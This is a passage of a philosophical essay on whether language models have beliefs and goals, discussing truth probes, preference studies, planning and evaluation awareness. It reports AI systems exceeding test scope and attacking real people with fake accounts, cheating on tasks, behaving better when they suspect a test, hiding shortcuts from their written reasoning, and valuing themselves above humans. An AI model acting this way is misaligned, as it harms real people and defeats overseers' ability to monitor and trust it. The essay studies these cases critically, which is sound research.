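Attributing beliefs to a system in any of these senses doesn't by itself show that it is conscious. Lederman and Mahowald say so explicitly about interpretationism, which concerns patterns of behaviour, and quasi-beliefs require even less. Representationalists look for states with content and a causal role, and a state might have both without being consciously experienced. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly defends our everyday practice of attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to models, as long as we understand these in an undemanding way, but recommends more caution about conscious experience.

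Searle held that a state isn't really mental unless it could in principle become conscious. If he is right, proving that a model had real beliefs would also prove that it was capable of consciousness. But Searle wouldn't accept successful interpretation as proof of real beliefs, so on his view the recipes without peanuts wouldn't prove either one.

Moral status is more closely connected with desire. On one theory of wellbeing, a being's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that leading theories of mind and wellbeing together imply that some existing AI systems can be better or worse off, and they question whether this requires consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein more cautiously agree that desires matter to whether something can be harmed, but allow that consciousness may also be necessary.

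Whether it is always bad to frustrate a desire depends on what counts as a desire. An interpretationist who accepts that Block's machine has desires can hardly say that it is. Otherwise, she would have to say that switching the machine off halfway through the hour could harm it, though all it does is look up the next line.

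## What tests of AI systems show about their beliefs and goals

To find out whether somebody thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can let her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this won't work with a language model, because we can't pay it and don't know whether it would care about money. We can ask the model what it believes, but its answer is one more output to interpret. However, researchers can inspect the numbers inside a model, change some of them to see what happens, and start each conversation from exactly the same state.

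Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for a state that marks claims as true or false and helps to produce its output. They set four standards for calling such a state belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is usually right about settled facts that we would expect the model to have learned.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, and stays the same when we rephrase a claim. It also covers combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
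- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as the sizes of numbers and the locations of cities.
- **Use:** it helps to guide what the model does.

A state can meet each standard more or less fully. "Coherence" here means little more than consistency, as it did for Davidson. A model could meet this standard without connecting its beliefs the way a good reading connects John's exam with his happiness.

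The accuracy standard is a version of the principle of charity. Lewis would have asked what the model ought to believe given its evidence, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this approach is more appealing in principle. But it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet. Herrmann and Levinstein also want beliefs to explain why models succeed at so many tasks, and true beliefs explain success better than reasonable mistakes do.

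### Truth probes

A *probe* is a small, separate program that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Researchers usually build a truth probe like this:

1. They give the model many sentences that they know to be true or false.
2. They record the activations that each sentence produces at one stage of processing.
3. They train the probe to predict from these activations whether the sentence was true.
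4. They test it on new sentences.

The probe does not take the sentences themselves as input. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to a brain scan that shows whether someone believes the claim she is considering.

Probes can be very accurate. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Their probes used the model's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

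Truth has been harder to detect. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported truth probes that were right most of the time, but their test sentences included no negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. The probes had apparently detected something that usually goes with truth in affirmative sentences. It might have been how often "Paris" and "capital of France" occur together, which doesn't help distinguish "Paris is the capital of France" from "Paris is not the capital of France".

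Later researchers had more success. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that Marks and Tegmark found a clear pattern separating true from false statements in sufficiently large models. Probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others. Bürger and colleagues then found that models keep track of truth in two ways. One signal depends only on whether a sentence is true, while the other also depends on whether it contains a negation. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the second signal could mislead a probe:

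| Sentence | True? | General signal | Signal affected by negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penguins can fly | No | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Training a probe only on affirmative sentences doesn't force it to separate the two signals, so it might add them together. It would then classify every affirmative sentence correctly but be unable to tell true negated sentences from false ones. A probe trained on both kinds can learn to use only the general signal. The lack of negated sentences in training is probably not the whole explanation, because Azaria and Mitchell's method still failed when Herrmann and Levinstein included some.

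Better test sentences can't rule out every other explanation for a probe's score. Researchers have to use facts that everyone accepts, which are also easy to verify online and widely believed by scientists. On these facts, a probe that detected what scientists believe would get the same score as one that detected what the model believes.

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training a probe to be consistent. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a consistent probe should give opposite verdicts on the claim that it does and the claim that it doesn't. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile too. Beliefs that most Westerners share are also fairly consistent, so we can't tell from consistency whose beliefs the probe has found.

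Large models seem to have internal states that track truth across many subjects, and there is some evidence that the models use these states. Marks and Tegmark made a model treat false statements as true, and vice versa, by altering its activations. Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided, however, about whether such states guide action as beliefs do.

### Choices between outcomes

Researchers have also used consistency to look for preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to say which outcome they would prefer by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, swapped the order of the options and pooled the answers.

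They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome a value. They allowed this value to vary a little from one occasion to the next, so that a model could sometimes choose the outcome it usually ranked lower. If *μ* is an outcome's average value and *σ*² measures how much the value varies, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) ÷ √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

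The function Φ turns the result into a probability, which is 0.5 when the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as the gap between them grows. Suppose a parrot has an average value of 2, a kettle 1 and an umbrella 0, and *σ*² is 0.5 for each. The model should choose the parrot over the kettle 84% of the time, and the kettle over the umbrella equally often. It should choose the parrot over the umbrella about 98% of the time. If it chooses between the parrot and the umbrella at random, these values don't describe its preferences.

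Such values fitted the larger models better, and those models were also more decisive and more consistent across different versions of the same question. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers the parrot to the kettle, the kettle to the umbrella and the umbrella to the parrot. Random choices between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all such trios, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

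The researchers concluded that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that some of these values are alarming, such as a model valuing itself above human beings. The first conclusion is reasonable if it means only that one ranking predicts most of a model's answers. But pooling the answers from both orders of the options can hide the effect of order. A model that always chose option A would choose the parrot in one order and the kettle in the other, so the pooled answers would make it look indifferent between them. Pooling is a sensible way to stop the order from distorting the ranking, but judging how stable a preference is also requires looking at the separate answers.

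A bigger difficulty is that a model can rank options consistently without ranking them by what it wants. A person who always chose what her grandmother would approve of could also avoid cycles. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about the anti-rational Ada implies that consistent choices can't identify an agent's wants without further assumptions. The models were also answering a questionnaire and didn't have to act on their answers.

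### Comparing answers with actions

A better test would check whether a model acts on its answers. In a 2025 study that Friedman and Duede describe, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then gave them a related choice, such as which kind of cutlery to use. Next, the models debated the question, tried to persuade one another, or read about it. When the researchers repeated the test, the models' stated views had shifted significantly, and their choices had changed accordingly.

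The agreement between answers and choices is some evidence that the same state produced both. But the views were not very stable, so a view a model states at the start of a conversation may poorly predict what it will do after an hour of research.

In a more serious case, a model's answers did not match its actions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into computers. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)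 reports that it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. In its reasoning, the model often concluded from bad arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

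The model may have believed its answer and not cared about the harm. Or it may have had the belief when it answered the question but not used it when it attacked, as Lewis once failed to combine his beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway. A reminder that the people are real might stop the attack if the model isn't using what it knows, but should make little difference if it doesn't care.

### Evidence of plans

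Pursuing a goal usually takes several steps, so researchers have also looked for signs that models plan. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the way models play games suggestive but inconclusive evidence of planning, because they worry that models' behaviour is unstable.

Other researchers have looked for plans inside models. A model writing a rhyming couplet can represent the last word of a line in advance, and this affects the words it writes before it. Friedman and Duede discuss an analysis by Williams, who asks whether such states are intentions. The states seem to direct the writing, and some concern words at least ten places ahead. But people who intend something usually stop considering the alternatives. In one example, a model had apparently settled on "hat", but the alternative rhyme "cat" continued to influence the line. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they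 differ from human ones.

Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B, and often carry out Plan A in a way that leaves it open. Someone who intends to drive to work may still check the train times. This is a good objection to treating the influence of "cat" as proof that the model lacks intentions. Whether "cat" was a fallback or interference depends on what the model would do if it could no longer use "hat", which we can't tell from a single couplet.

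### Playing a role

Suppose a hotel chain instructs a model to be a concierge who adores the hotel. The model tells every guest that it hopes they will stay another night, and it refuses to give directions to cheaper hotels. This behaviour fits equally well with the model wanting the guests to stay and with it producing what such a concierge would say and do. Consistent behaviour doesn't show which reading is right, because an actor can stay in character as Macbeth for a whole performance without sharing Macbeth's goals.

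Just as we can wait until a play is over before judging what an actor wants, we can remove the model's instruction or replace it with another role, and see whether it still prefers longer stays. But a model without instructions may still be playing the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to be. Role-playing is also an alternative explanation for Mazeika and colleagues' results, since a model that always answered as the same character would have few cycles in its preferences. Geng and colleagues' models may similarly have kept playing their roles from the debate, rather than changed their minds.

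A role that a model plays in every conversation may not differ from a real set of preferences. Someone who attributes only quasi-desires, in Chalmers's sense, can say that the concierge has them without deciding whether it is only playing a role. But the distinction matters to anyone who wants to predict what the model will do when a different company uses it.

### Suspecting a test

A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) discusses this problem. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

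That figure doesn't tell us whether the suspicion changed what the model did. A candidate who knows she is taking a driving test may drive as she always does. Anthropic tried to find out by inspecting the model's internal states, as cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of audits, these states appeared to connect awareness of a test with a choice the model made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or whether it made that behavior better or worse.

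In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave two other Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
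| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line had little effect on the older model but a large effect on the newer one. These results come from a single artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in the scoring of a more ordinary programming task, so low rates of cheating on obvious traps may be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

The same doubt arose after the Mythos 5 incident. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they were more aware of the evaluation. Good behavior in a test is consistent with both explanations.

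A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also seem to excuse bad behaviour. If Mythos 5 attacked people because it took them to be simulated, we might expect it to leave real people alone. But the claim about simulation may have been a justification for the attack rather than the reason for it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's arguments for that claim were invalid, and they found similar problems in models from other companies. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, especially as the people in the original incident were real.

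### Reasoning shaped by training

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Training can change this reasoning without changing a model's aims, even though the reasoning looks like the best evidence of those aims. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which this seems to have happened. Dragan and Popa explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that when Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts, it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

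*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results: words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Somebody who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had become more honest.

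Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say, from 100 to 126. The number the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a modest improvement while the problem was getting worse.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change. The result also shows why a model's reasoning and its answers to questions about its goals may not be independent evidence. If the same training has led a model to omit shortcuts from both, their agreement adds no support beyond what either provides alone.

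A model may also leave things out of its written reasoning without any such penalty. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model made by OpenAI, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model that AISI had tested could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. So a model could carry out a fairly complicated plan without writing it down, and the absence of a goal from its reasoning is only weak evidence that it doesn't have that goal.

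### Can probes replace behaviour?

Friedman and Duede argue that probes of a model's internal states can't replace observing its behaviour in many different settings, even if models can adapt what they say and do to a test. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial, build every argument on it and never contradict it, without believing it. If the client later asks to look after her savings, she may refuse.

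During the trial, the barrister's acceptance that her client is innocent could be consistent, guide what she does and even be accurate. To find out whether she also believes it, we have to change the setting or the stakes, because beliefs respond to evidence and tend to stay the same when the stakes change, whereas we accept things for particular purposes. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences doesn't let us distinguish belief from acceptance.

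Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes find the concepts a model uses. In the Othello experiments, researchers got very different results when they labelled the pieces by whose turn it was instead of by colour. A researcher who looks only for her own concepts may therefore miss the ones the model uses.

They draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another's signals. Biologists had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that prey produces much more localised signals. This observation of behaviour led them to test localised signals, and they discovered a filtering mechanism inside the fish that they would otherwise have missed.

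Friedman and Duede suggest varying four things when we test a language model:

- its training and standing instructions;
- the kind of prompt, for instance a request for information or an attempt to persuade;
- the tools it can use, such as email or a search engine;
- how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on.

They recommend *severe* tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. A questionnaire is rarely a severe test of a model's goals, because a model with quite different goals could easily give the same answers. They accept that progress with this method is slow, since a result in one setting may not hold in another.

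A defender of probes could suggest training them on activations from many settings, with high and low stakes. Friedman and Duede say only that designing such a data set would be a research project in itself, which doesn't show that it is impossible. But to label the data, researchers would first need to know which cases were beliefs and which were acceptances, and they would have to learn that from behaviour.

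Behavioural tests also have limits. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and suspects one in almost every run, varying the prompt may never reveal how it behaves when it doesn't. Examining its internal states can show whether it suspected a test, even when it doesn't mention this. Friedman and Duede don't reject such methods, but say they can't be the largest part of the story. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* reports that Chalmers would infer a system's attitudes from its internal states and behaviour together, and thinks no current method is enough alone. The two kinds of evidence also fail in different ways, which makes their agreement more informative.

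### Two explanations of one result

The experiment with Fable 5.2 shows how this could work in practice. At least two hypotheses about the model's goal explain why it cheated less when the prompt included the extra line:

- **Compliance:** it was trying to do what the user wanted, and took the line as a hint that the user didn't want shortcuts.
- **Avoiding detection:** it was trying to get a high score, and avoided shortcuts when it expected somebody to notice them.

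Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a clear rule against shortcuts to every prompt and including the line about measuring behaviour in only half. If the model was only unsure what the user wanted, the rule removes the doubt, so the line should make no further difference. If it was avoiding detection, it should still cheat more often when the line is missing.

Suppose, for illustration, that when the prompt includes the rule but not the line, a compliant model would cheat in 5% of runs and a model avoiding detection would cheat in 30%. The table gives the probability of two possible results in ten runs.

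| Result | If compliant | If avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|
| No cheating | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Cheating in three runs | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Ten honest runs would favour compliance by about 21 to 1, and three dishonest ones would favour avoiding detection by about 25 to 1. This is a fairly severe test of compliance, because a model avoiding detection would pass it only about 3% of the time. If both hypotheses predict the same rate of cheating when the line is present, ten honest runs with the line would not help us decide between them.

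The honest result would be less decisive if the model had suspected a test even without the line. Researchers could check its internal states for signs of suspicion and give less weight to runs that showed them. If few runs did, they could reasonably predict that the model would follow a clear rule in similar programming tasks, even when nobody had mentioned a test. They would need new tests before predicting the same for a model with access to somebody's email.
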